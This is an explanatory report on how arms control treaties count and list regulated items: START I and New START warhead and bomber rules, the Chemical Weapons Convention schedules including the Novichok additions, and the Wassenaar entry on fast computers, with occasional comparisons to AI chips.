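Washington and Moscow signed START I on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties applied the warhead limit using agreed numbers rather than a count of actual warheads. The treaty's annex of definitions, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines a warhead as "a unit of account". A memorandum listed the agreed number for each existing missile type, such as eight for the American Trident II and three for the Minuteman III. Under this attribution rule, neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its type's number.

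Other rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty* applied the same principle to launchers. A silo or submarine tube counted as containing a missile even when it was empty. If a country stored a missile in separate stages, the first stage counted as the whole missile. A new silo counted once its builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first. Without the twelve-month rule, a country could have kept a silo out of the total by leaving it almost finished.

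The rules counted many bombers as fewer warheads than they could carry. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, up to 150 bombers, and each Soviet one counted as eight, up to 180. Beyond those numbers, a bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. The gap was large, because some American bombers could carry 20 weapons and Russian ones up to 16, according to Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

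A bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 km with a 7,500 kg load, or if its owner had equipped it for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. An outsider cannot easily measure range, but satellites can measure size, so any bomber type with a planform area (roughly, its area seen from above) of more than 310 square metres was presumed heavy unless its owner satisfied the other side that it met neither criterion. This put the burden of proof on the country that knew the facts. Aircraft used only for maritime operations were exempt, and the two sides left 37 Soviet Bear D aircraft out of the count on that basis. The Soviet Union gave written assurances about them and supported these with exhibitions, according to an American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

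START I also relaxed SALT II's requirement for visible differences. Variants had to be "distinguishable" by their functional and external differences taken together, which could include ones that only an inspector on the ground would see. That was possible because START I, unlike SALT II, let each side inspect the other's bases.

### New missiles and lighter loads

Missile types developed after START I was signed had no agreed number of warheads, so the treaty counted each type as carrying the largest number its owner had tested on it. A country could cheat by having a missile go through the motions of releasing a warhead without releasing one, so the treaty counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead. A test that released three warheads and went through the motions five more times counted as eight. A country could also test a large missile with only a few warheads and add more later. To prevent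 this, the treaty set a minimum for most new types, based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can send towards its targets. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that missile, rounded down. An imaginary missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kg and warheads of 180 kg would count as carrying at least six warheads (1,200 ÷ 180 = 6.67), even if it had flown with four.

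The parties counted a missile as new if it differed from every earlier type in at least one of six ways.

| Feature | Change required for a new type |
| --- | --- |
| Number of stages | Any |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any |
| Launch weight | 10% or more |
| Length of the first stage, or of the missile without its front section | 10% or more |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5% or more |
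| Throw-weight | An increase of 21% or more, with a change of at least 5% in the length of the first stage |

Under the treaty, whether a country wanted a missile to count as a new type depended on its plans, whereas designers usually want to stay on the unregulated side of a threshold. The treaty barred both sides from raising the number of warheads counted for an existing type, so a country that wanted several warheads on a single-warhead missile had to change the design enough to make it a new type. Pifer describes this as the purpose of the provision, which in effect made the country build a new missile. But the treaty also banned new types of heavy land-based missile, so a country that wanted to modernise one had reason to keep its changes small.

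A country could also ask for a missile to count as carrying fewer warheads, which arms controllers call downloading. START I restricted this tightly because removed warheads are easy to put back. Each side could subtract at most 1,250 warheads from its total by downloading, and the United States could take at most 500 of these from missiles other than the Minuteman III. A country could not keep missiles of the same type with different numbers of warheads at one land base, so inspectors did not have to work out which version was in which silo. For larger reductions, and for any reduction on the Minuteman III, the country had to destroy the platform that holds the warheads and fit a new one. Neither side could download its heavy land-based missiles at all.

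### New START and the actual count

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between the two START treaties, had no common counting rules. It set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and each country decided for itself which of its warheads counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the United States rejected any counting rule that would have made it eliminate the missiles and warheads it took out of service. The United States chose to count weapons in storage at bomber bases as deployed. As a result, according to Kristensen, it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, where they no longer counted.

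New START, signed in 2010, gave each side seven years to meet three limits: 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. For missiles, it replaced attribution with an actual count of re-entry vehicles, including any with conventional warheads.

| Item | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile | A fixed number of warheads for its type | The re-entry vehicles on that missile |
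| Bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 warheads (American) or 8 (Soviet), up to a set number of aircraft | 1 warhead |
| Other nuclear bomber | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |
| Bomber converted to conventional weapons | No warheads, but within a separate limit of 75 aircraft | Outside the limits |
| Empty silo or submarine tube | Counted as if loaded | Within the limit of 800 only |

The change suited the United States because, as Pifer explains, the navy loaded different numbers of warheads on different Trident missiles, and assigning the same number to every Trident would have overstated the total. But inspectors had to look at individual missiles more often to check an actual count. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

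The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) requires each side to exhibit new types and confirm their technical characteristics. Pifer, writing before either government had published the text, reported that it had no new-type rule. A missile's type no longer determined how many warheads it counted as, so whether a missile was a new type mattered much less.

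### One force under both treaties

Suppose a country has 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, 240 Trident II missiles with four each, 40 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles, and 16 bombers that can each carry 16 bombs. This imaginary force roughly resembles American forces under New START.

| Part of the force | Weapons it can deliver as loaded | START I count | New START count |
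| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Minuteman III | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 240 Trident II | 960 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 40 cruise missile bombers | 800 | 400 | 40 |
| 16 bombers with bombs | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 2,416 | 3,536 | 1,416 |

The force counts as having about 1,100 more warheads under START I than it could deliver with fully loaded bombers, and 1,000 fewer under New START. It has 696 missiles and bombers, just under New START's limit of 700.

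The two treaties' totals also change differently when the owner adds or removes warheads. Restoring every Minuteman III to three warheads would leave the START I total at 3,536 but raise the New START total by 800 to 2,216, far above the limit. Removing one warhead from every Trident II would lower the New START total by 240. The START I total would fall only if the owner declared the change under the downloading rules. The owner could reduce it by 800 by declaring the Minuteman III a single-warhead missile. But declaring the Trident II a four-warhead missile would subtract another 960, well above the 500 that START I allowed for such types.

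Estimates for the real arsenals show the same pattern. The START I figures below come from Pifer and are for July 2009. The last column gives Kristensen's calculation for 2010, and the middle column combines estimates from both.

| Country | Counted under START I | Actually deployed | Counted under New START rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | More than 5,900 | 2,100 to 2,200 | About 1,650 |
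| Russia | Almost 3,900 | 2,600 to 2,700 | About 1,740 |

Under START I's counting rules, the United States had about 2,000 more warheads than Russia. Under New START's, it had slightly fewer. Russia actually had more warheads deployed. START I's count was closer to what the missiles could carry fully loaded, and New START's was closer to what they normally carried. Negotiators would face a similar choice between rated and actual capacity with AI chips.

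Counting only the warheads actually loaded on missiles leaves the empty places unregulated. Pifer treated this as an advantage for the United States, which planned to keep many of the warheads it removed. He estimated that if Russia cheated, the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months. Russia had little spare room on its missiles, so it could add far fewer warheads even though both countries had the same limit.

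### The argument over one warhead per bomber

The US government defended the rule of counting each bomber as one warhead in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so the rule for missiles would have given every bomber a count of zero and ignored the weapons in bunkers on or near the airfield. Counting one was a compromise, and the government justified the low number by arguing that bombers are slow and unsuited to a surprise first strike. Pifer adds that crews can turn back and that bombers have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. He notes that American negotiators had sought favourable treatment for bombers for about 40 years.

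Another, less principled reason for the one-per-bomber rule was that the United States wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases and Russia refused, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010). The Center was unsure why, but suggested that Russia may not have wanted inspectors at those bases, or may simply have wanted to keep treating weapons there as not deployed, as it had under the Moscow Treaty. The Center supported the rule anyway. It argued that counting one weapon per bomber overstates the number deployed if "deployed" means loaded on the aircraft, and understates it only if the term includes weapons stored at the base.

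Kristensen called the rule of counting each bomber as one weapon "fake". A base with 22 nuclear-equipped B-52s would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds, and the 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36. He calculated that the rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, more than all the other nuclear-armed states had combined. He asked why the parties, if they had to choose an arbitrary number, didn't choose ten, as in START I. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that a country already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have had to remove only 150 warheads to reach 1,550, and might not have had to remove any because the rule undercounted bomber weapons.

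Kristensen's most serious objection is that the bomber discount left room under the limit for more warheads on fast missiles, which the discount was supposed to discourage. New START allowed this because it had no separate limit on missile warheads, whereas START I had capped them at 4,900. However, if stored bomber weapons had counted, both governments would probably have insisted on a ceiling higher than 1,550. The rule made the treaty a poor measure of the two arsenals, but it is less clear that it led either country to deploy more weapons than it otherwise would have.

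### Deployed, non-deployed and converted

Under New START, a launcher's status could change from week to week. A silo counted as deployed while it held a missile. When a crew removed the missile for maintenance, both the silo and the missile became non-deployed, and the owner had to notify the other side within five days. The 24 empty tubes on a Trident submarine in a long overhaul all counted as non-deployed until the navy reloaded them. A bomber became non-deployed when it arrived at a repair facility.

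This was more accurate than START I's rule that an empty tube counted as full, but on its own it would have let a country keep hundreds of empty launchers and load them all in a crisis. According to the American analysis, the limit of 800 on all launchers and bombers was meant to prevent that, because a country with the full 700 deployed could have only 100 non-deployed ones. The treaty did not cap spare missiles, but the parties agreed to ban systems for reloading launchers rapidly, as the Arms Control Association notes.

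A country could permanently remove a launcher or bomber from the count only by eliminating it or converting it to a use outside the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes New START's conversion and elimination procedures as far less demanding than those in START I. Once a country had converted or eliminated its last nuclear-equipped bomber of a type, the limits no longer applied to that type. Until then, converted bombers had to be distinguishable from nuclear-equipped ones, and the two could not share an air base unless the parties agreed otherwise.

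The United States met its limits partly by converting some B-52H bombers and some missile tubes on its Trident submarines. Russia never accepted that the conversions were effective. If Russia was right, those aircraft and tubes still counted, and the United States could have been over the limits. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, think the United States chose its method for converting the tubes in good faith, but would probably have raised the same objection if Russia had used that method.

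Vaddi and Acton suggest requiring future conversions to use a method that Russia had already accepted, and having the United States redo the disputed tubes. The United States had earlier rebuilt every missile tube on four Trident submarines to launch conventional cruise missiles, and Moscow had recognised those tubes as converted. Vaddi and Acton consider the bombers a smaller problem and would accept the existing B-52H conversions. But both countries were developing new bombers and might equip only some of them for nuclear weapons, so they would exempt the conventional ones only if they were at separate bases.

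In March 2019 the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, said Russia would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States addressed Russia's complaint about conversions. By the time Vaddi and Acton wrote, Russia was offering an extension without conditions, though it still would not say that the United States was in full compliance. The two countries extended the treaty for five years on 3 February 2021, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

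### New kinds of strategic weapons

New START limited land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. A party could only raise any other weapon as a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the joint commission, and the treaty did not say that the weapon would then count or oblige the other side to agree to anything. SALT II had gone further for bombers by including future types that could do a heavy bomber's job as well as existing ones could, although the parties still had to agree on the criteria. START I had banned several weapons, including long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft, missile launchers on the seabed and nuclear weapons in orbit.

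New START's provision came into use when Russia developed new weapons. One was Avangard, a vehicle that separates from a rocket and glides to its target. Russia accepted that Avangard counted because it flew on a missile the treaty already covered, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. Russia was also developing a torpedo and a cruise missile that were nuclear-powered and would carry nuclear warheads. Russian officials said that some of their new systems did not count because they did not meet the treaty's definitions of missile launchers or heavy bombers. Vaddi and Acton concede that the definitions may not have covered the torpedo and the cruise missile. Neither was likely to enter service before the treaty ended, so the gap did little damage at the time.

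For a later treaty, they propose that any new kind of weapon with strategic range should count automatically, and that the commission should settle only how to count and inspect it. The parties would also agree on open-ended lists of weapons they would and would not regard as new kinds. Under New START, a country could keep a new weapon outside the limits by withholding agreement, but under the proposal it could only hold up the arrangements for counting it. It could still argue that the weapon was not a new kind, which is presumably why the proposal includes the lists.

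Vaddi and Acton also point out that a country could mount long-range ballistic or gliding missiles on older bombers that are not counted, such as converted B-52Hs or Russia's Backfires. The Backfire had been a problem for negotiators since 1975.

### The end of New START

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023 but promised to keep to the numerical limits, according to *New START*, an encyclopedia article. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the extension of up to five years that it allowed, so the limits could continue only through a new agreement or if both sides chose to observe them.

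Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When that period ended, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no dialogue was under way. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the American wish to be able to deploy more weapons quickly, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and Gatilov was making a case, but the United States does have the spare capacity to do this. New START had allowed it to keep that capacity by counting actual loads.

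In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

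### How hard the limits pressed

The treaty texts and the 2009 and 2010 estimates are good evidence of how much a counting rule can change a total, but weaker evidence that parties follow such rules when they badly want to exceed the limits. Russia itself proposed a limit of 500 launchers in 2009, and Kristensen expected it to have about 400 missiles and bombers by 2017, so the limit of 700 hardly constrained it. The United States did have to remove launchers to comply, and the longest-running compliance dispute was about how it did so.

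Outsiders also cannot check most of the record. New START barred the release of the weapons' unique identifiers, the coordinates of sites and the diagrams that inspectors used, unless both sides agreed. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, American inspectors could not confirm that it was keeping its promise to stay within the limits. The treaties involved two governments and, by the end, covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, few enough for inspectors to follow individually. They provide no experience of counting mass-produced goods that private companies own.

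## How the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals and covers unlisted ones

Unlike the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to goods that private companies mass-produce. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and had 193 members by 2019. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Many chemicals that can serve as weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. For some of them, the declaration rules in the official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, include a band for production above 100,000 tonnes a year. Because the negotiators could not simply ban such chemicals, they wrote a broad rule about purpose to define what is forbidden. They also wrote three lists, called schedules, that mainly determine what countries must declare and open to inspection.

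### A definition based on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. Under the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

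Article II permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A laboratory that keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks meets both conditions, because the purpose is permitted and the quantity fits it. Ten tonnes would fail the second condition, even if the staff intended only to test masks.

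Police may therefore use tear gas against a riot, but an army may not use the same canister as a method of warfare. Article II does not define "law enforcement", which leaves room for argument about where it ends.

The criterion covers chemicals, and a separate clause covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. These count as chemical weapons even when empty. Under another clause, a plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if its final stage makes a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. The clause exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne. It also exempts plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3% of the output, provided the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

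### Why people mistake the schedules for the ban

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that its schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Even specialists describe the listed chemicals as banned or as chemical weapons. When the convention's members added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, the Arms Control Association titled its article *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. India's National Authority CWC, the government office responsible for the convention, describes Schedule 1 chemicals as "i.e. Chemical Weapons". The magazine Chemistry World corrected its headline on the 2019 change because the convention tightly restricts the listed chemicals but does not ban them outright.

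The mistake is understandable, because the rules for Schedule 1 do more than require declarations. A country may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. It may not transfer them to a country outside the convention. For most companies, these rules amount to a ban. But a hospital laboratory can lawfully have a little saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison with diagnostic uses. And filling a shell with a toxic chemical makes a chemical weapon even if the chemical is unlisted.

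The clearest example is chlorine, which is not on any schedule, but whose use as a weapon in Syria still violated the convention, as Chemistry World explained. Its absence from the schedules affects only monitoring. Chlorine contains no carbon, so it also falls outside the convention's catch-all rule for organic chemicals, and a factory that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare. Inspectors could visit such a factory only under special procedures, such as challenge inspections, which no country has ever requested.

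### How an entry describes a chemical

Under the annex's criteria, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use that countries have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for some other reason. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

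The simplest entries name a single substance, such as ricin in Schedule 1 or phosgene in Schedule 3. These work like the type lists in the CFE Treaty and have the same weakness, since a slightly different substance is not on the list. For many agents, the drafters therefore listed a family, defined by a common structure and the groups of atoms that may vary within it. Sarin and soman appear only as examples of one family. Under a general rule, the schedule includes every combination of the groups in the entry's brackets, whether or not anyone has made it. In the American version of the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security labels such entries "Family" and adds that they are not limited to the examples.

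Family entries can cover too much, so some have exemptions. One family of precursors in Schedule 2 has two interchangeable positions, and each can hold any of four groups, which gives ten combinations. The entry exempts two of these by name, along with certain salts, leaving eight. Another Schedule 2 entry covers any chemical with a particular feature around a phosphorus atom, except those already in Schedule 1. It has no fixed number of members, and its only named exemption is fonofos, an insecticide.

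Most named chemicals and examples also have a registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known substances. The numbers help customs officers and companies because one substance can have several names. But a chemical can be on a schedule without one. The 2018 proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands described its two examples as having no known number. The numbers first appeared in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), nearly four weeks after the members adopted the change. According to India's National Authority CWC, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that countries had declared by the end of 2023, and identifies those without a registry number by the OPCW's own key.

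### Quantity thresholds

The amount that triggers a declaration depends on the schedule. The thresholds for Schedule 2 are in Part VII of the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the rest are in the parts that follow.

| Chemical | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg a year | 10 kg |
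| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals at a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

British guidance for companies still gave the same declaration thresholds in March 2025. For Schedule 2 chemicals, these are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025). A company that makes 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor every year therefore has to declare it but never receives a routine inspection for it.

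For Schedule 2 chemicals, the convention counts production, processing or consumption in any of the previous three years or the coming year, so a company cannot avoid a declaration by pausing for a year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it counts only production, in the previous year or the coming one.

Read literally, the Schedule 3 threshold applies to each plant and each chemical separately. If two plants on one site each made 25 tonnes of the same chemical, the site would make 50 tonnes without having to declare any of it. The definition of a plant as a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" limits this loophole, because two production lines in the same building would normally count as one plant. The 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled chemicals avoids this loophole because it applies to the whole site's output.

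Schedule 1 has much lower limits, and some of them apply to equipment. A country that makes these chemicals normally has to do so at one approved small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The country may also have one other facility that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further facilities that each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare their production.

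### Low concentrations in mixtures

A scheduled chemical may make up only a small part of a commercial product. The convention generally requires no declaration for mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk.

The convention does not define a low concentration and left its members to agree guidelines later. They took a long time to do so for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013), published 16 years after the convention entered into force, includes the decision on those limits among the changes it incorporated.

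The choice of concentration limit can matter more than the weight thresholds. A plant that processes 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 2% of a toxic Schedule 2 chemical handles 2 tonnes of it, which is twenty times the declaration threshold. The plant could have nothing to declare under a 5% limit, while a 1% limit would require declarations from the plant and from many makers of products from which the chemical can't practically be recovered. A limit based on concentration alone would also let a company avoid declarations by diluting a chemical, which is presumably why the text mentions ease of recovery.

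### The catch-all for other organic chemicals

A factory that makes no scheduled chemicals may still have equipment that could produce them. The convention therefore requires declarations from sites that synthesise large amounts of "discrete organic chemicals". These are identifiable carbon compounds other than carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. A lower threshold of 30 tonnes applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that recur throughout the schedules.

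The declaration gives the site's name, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a broad range for output, but it does not have to name the chemicals. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Inspectors who visit the other sites look mainly for undeclared production of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Even this broad definition is hard to apply. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added a flowchart for deciding whether a substance is a discrete organic chemical 25 years after the convention took effect. The UK government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives examples of chemicals that companies do and do not have to declare, and of processes that do not count as production.

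### Changing the schedules

The convention's main text is very hard to amend, because an amendment conference must adopt the change with no votes against it, and every country that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow a quicker procedure under Article XV and do not need ratification.

Any member can propose a change to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. The process takes about a year if nobody objects.

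If any member objects, the decision goes to the next annual Conference of all members. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. One country can therefore delay a change but not block it, whereas the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement change only by consensus.

### The Novichok additions

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. On 30 June, the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury who had found it in a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied carrying out the attack and has always denied making such agents.

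The agent was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but had not tried to list them, for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. Lists generally have this problem, because a country that proposes an entry reveals that it knows about the item. The general purpose criterion did not have this problem and already prohibited the use of a Novichok as a weapon.

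The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. Russia submitted a competing five-part proposal on 29 November. The first two parts covered only a small subset of the same two families, and the third covered one further Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group that some sources had described as alternative Novichok structures.

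The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission. It did not recommend Russia's proposal, because members disagreed about whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the joint proposal, so it went to the Conference. Without an objection, the two families could have been on the schedule by about mid-October.

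Russia then suggested merging the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused and wanted the Conference to vote on each separately. The OPCW's staff had also concluded that the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria. In September, Russia submitted a modified proposal without it, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, and CBW Events reported that the chair brought down the gavel once for both.

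The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. It was the first change to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification of the treaty, but members had already changed the verification rules in 1999 and 2005.

### What remained outside

Schedule 1 gained four entries, numbered 13 to 16. Entries 13 and 14 are the broad families from the joint proposal, entry 15 is Russia's single Novichok, and entry 16 contains two groups of carbamates. Costanzi and Koblentz argue that this left obvious gaps. Entry 15 names only one chemical, so its close relatives remain unlisted. Another family of Novichoks, which the former Soviet weapons chemist Vil Mirzayanov had described in a book, and many other carbamates are also missing. Costanzi and Koblentz recommend listing whole families so that nobody can avoid the schedule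 by slightly altering a listed chemical.

Listing a broad family can restrict chemicals with legitimate uses, including ones that nobody has made yet. For this reason, the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on the proposed additions in August 2019. The additions appear to have restricted few legitimate uses, since the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. The criteria for Schedule 1 also allow members to list a chemical because its structure closely resembles that of a listed one and it can be expected to have similar properties.

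In August 2020, ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok. Using the agent as a weapon was illegal even though, as the OPCW reported that October, it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the schedules.

Another gap was that countries did not have to declare a facility that had worked with the new chemicals if they had dismantled it before June 2020. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish its chemical weapons research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Russia's stated reason was that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that completing the demolition before June 2020 would also relieve Russia of having to declare the site. The Soviet Union had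 similarly benefited from knowing a date in advance when it moved its tanks beyond the Urals.

Listing did give inspectors something to check. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told Chemistry World that the OPCW monitors Schedule 1 chemicals "down to milligram quantities". This is true of transfers between countries, which generally require 30 days' notice whatever the amount, but not of synthesis in small research laboratories, because of the exemption for amounts below 100 g. Since 1999, transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use have been exempt from the 30 days' notice, though countries must still report them.

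### Whether inspectors can verify purpose

Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the drafters added the second condition, on types and quantities. If a company holds far more of a chemical than its stated purpose requires, the chemical does not qualify for the definition's exception, and nobody has to prove what the company was planning. The type of chemical can be equally informative, because a tonne of phosgene could plausibly be for industrial use but a tonne of sarin could not.

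The inspection rules put this into practice for Schedule 2. Companies must declare why they made or used each chemical, including the types of product that resulted and any countries they exported it to. Inspectors can then compare production, consumption and sales records with the declaration to look for missing material. They can also take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours.

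The checks are weaker for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice, normally have only 24 hours on site, and can see records only if the host country agrees. For these two groups combined, the number of inspections a country must accept each year is three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to 20. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 inspections a year, so each site would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average.

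Quantity is most useful as evidence when a weapons programme needs tonnes of a chemical that has few other uses. It is much less useful for chlorine, because a country that uses thousands of tonnes to treat water and make plastics could divert enough for an attack without noticeably changing its totals. AI chips would be closer to chlorine, since permitted and prohibited work can use similar amounts of the same hardware.

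A laboratory could also make a lethal amount of Novichok, which fit in a perfume bottle, without reaching any declaration threshold. In both Salisbury and Syria, the purpose became obvious only when someone used the chemical. The criterion gave other governments a clear legal basis for calling the attacks violations, but it had not helped inspectors find the chemicals beforehand.

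## How the Wassenaar control lists are written and amended

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Its lists change only if no member objects, unlike the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member.

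According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*, members agree to keep national export controls on everything in two shared lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. Each government decides whether to allow a particular sale. Every six months, members report their arms transfers to non-members, along with certain dual-use sales they approved or refused. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the arrangement in *Wassenaar Arrangement* as a voluntary association with no treaty or formal way to enforce compliance.

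The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War group of 17 countries that restricted sales to communist states. COCOM closed in March 1994, and its former members kept using its lists until the new body had its own. Russia, a former target of the controls, joined the negotiations in 1995 and helped to write their replacement.

### The entry on computers

Entry 4.A.3 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), on fast computers, uses most of the list's drafting tools in little more than a page. Its main clause sets a parameter threshold, covering digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 70 trillion weighted operations per second. The entry doesn't name any manufacturer or model.

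A two-page technical note explains how to calculate that figure. Only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long count. An exporter must add together processors that share memory, but not computers connected only by a local network. If the manufacturer states in a brochure that a computer can perform several operations at once, the exporter has to assume that it does.

Under the note, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, so a chip built only for the shorter formats common in AI would add nothing to a computer's total, however fast it was. A computer with a single H100 would probably fall below the threshold, because the chip is much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at those formats.

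Another clause covers circuit assemblies "specially designed or modified" to combine processors into a computer above the threshold. Without it, an exporter could ship a large computer in pieces. A note exempts assemblies designed for a product family whose largest version stays within the limit. An assembly for a family that stops at 60 trillion operations is exempt, while a similar one for a family that extends to 80 trillion is not.

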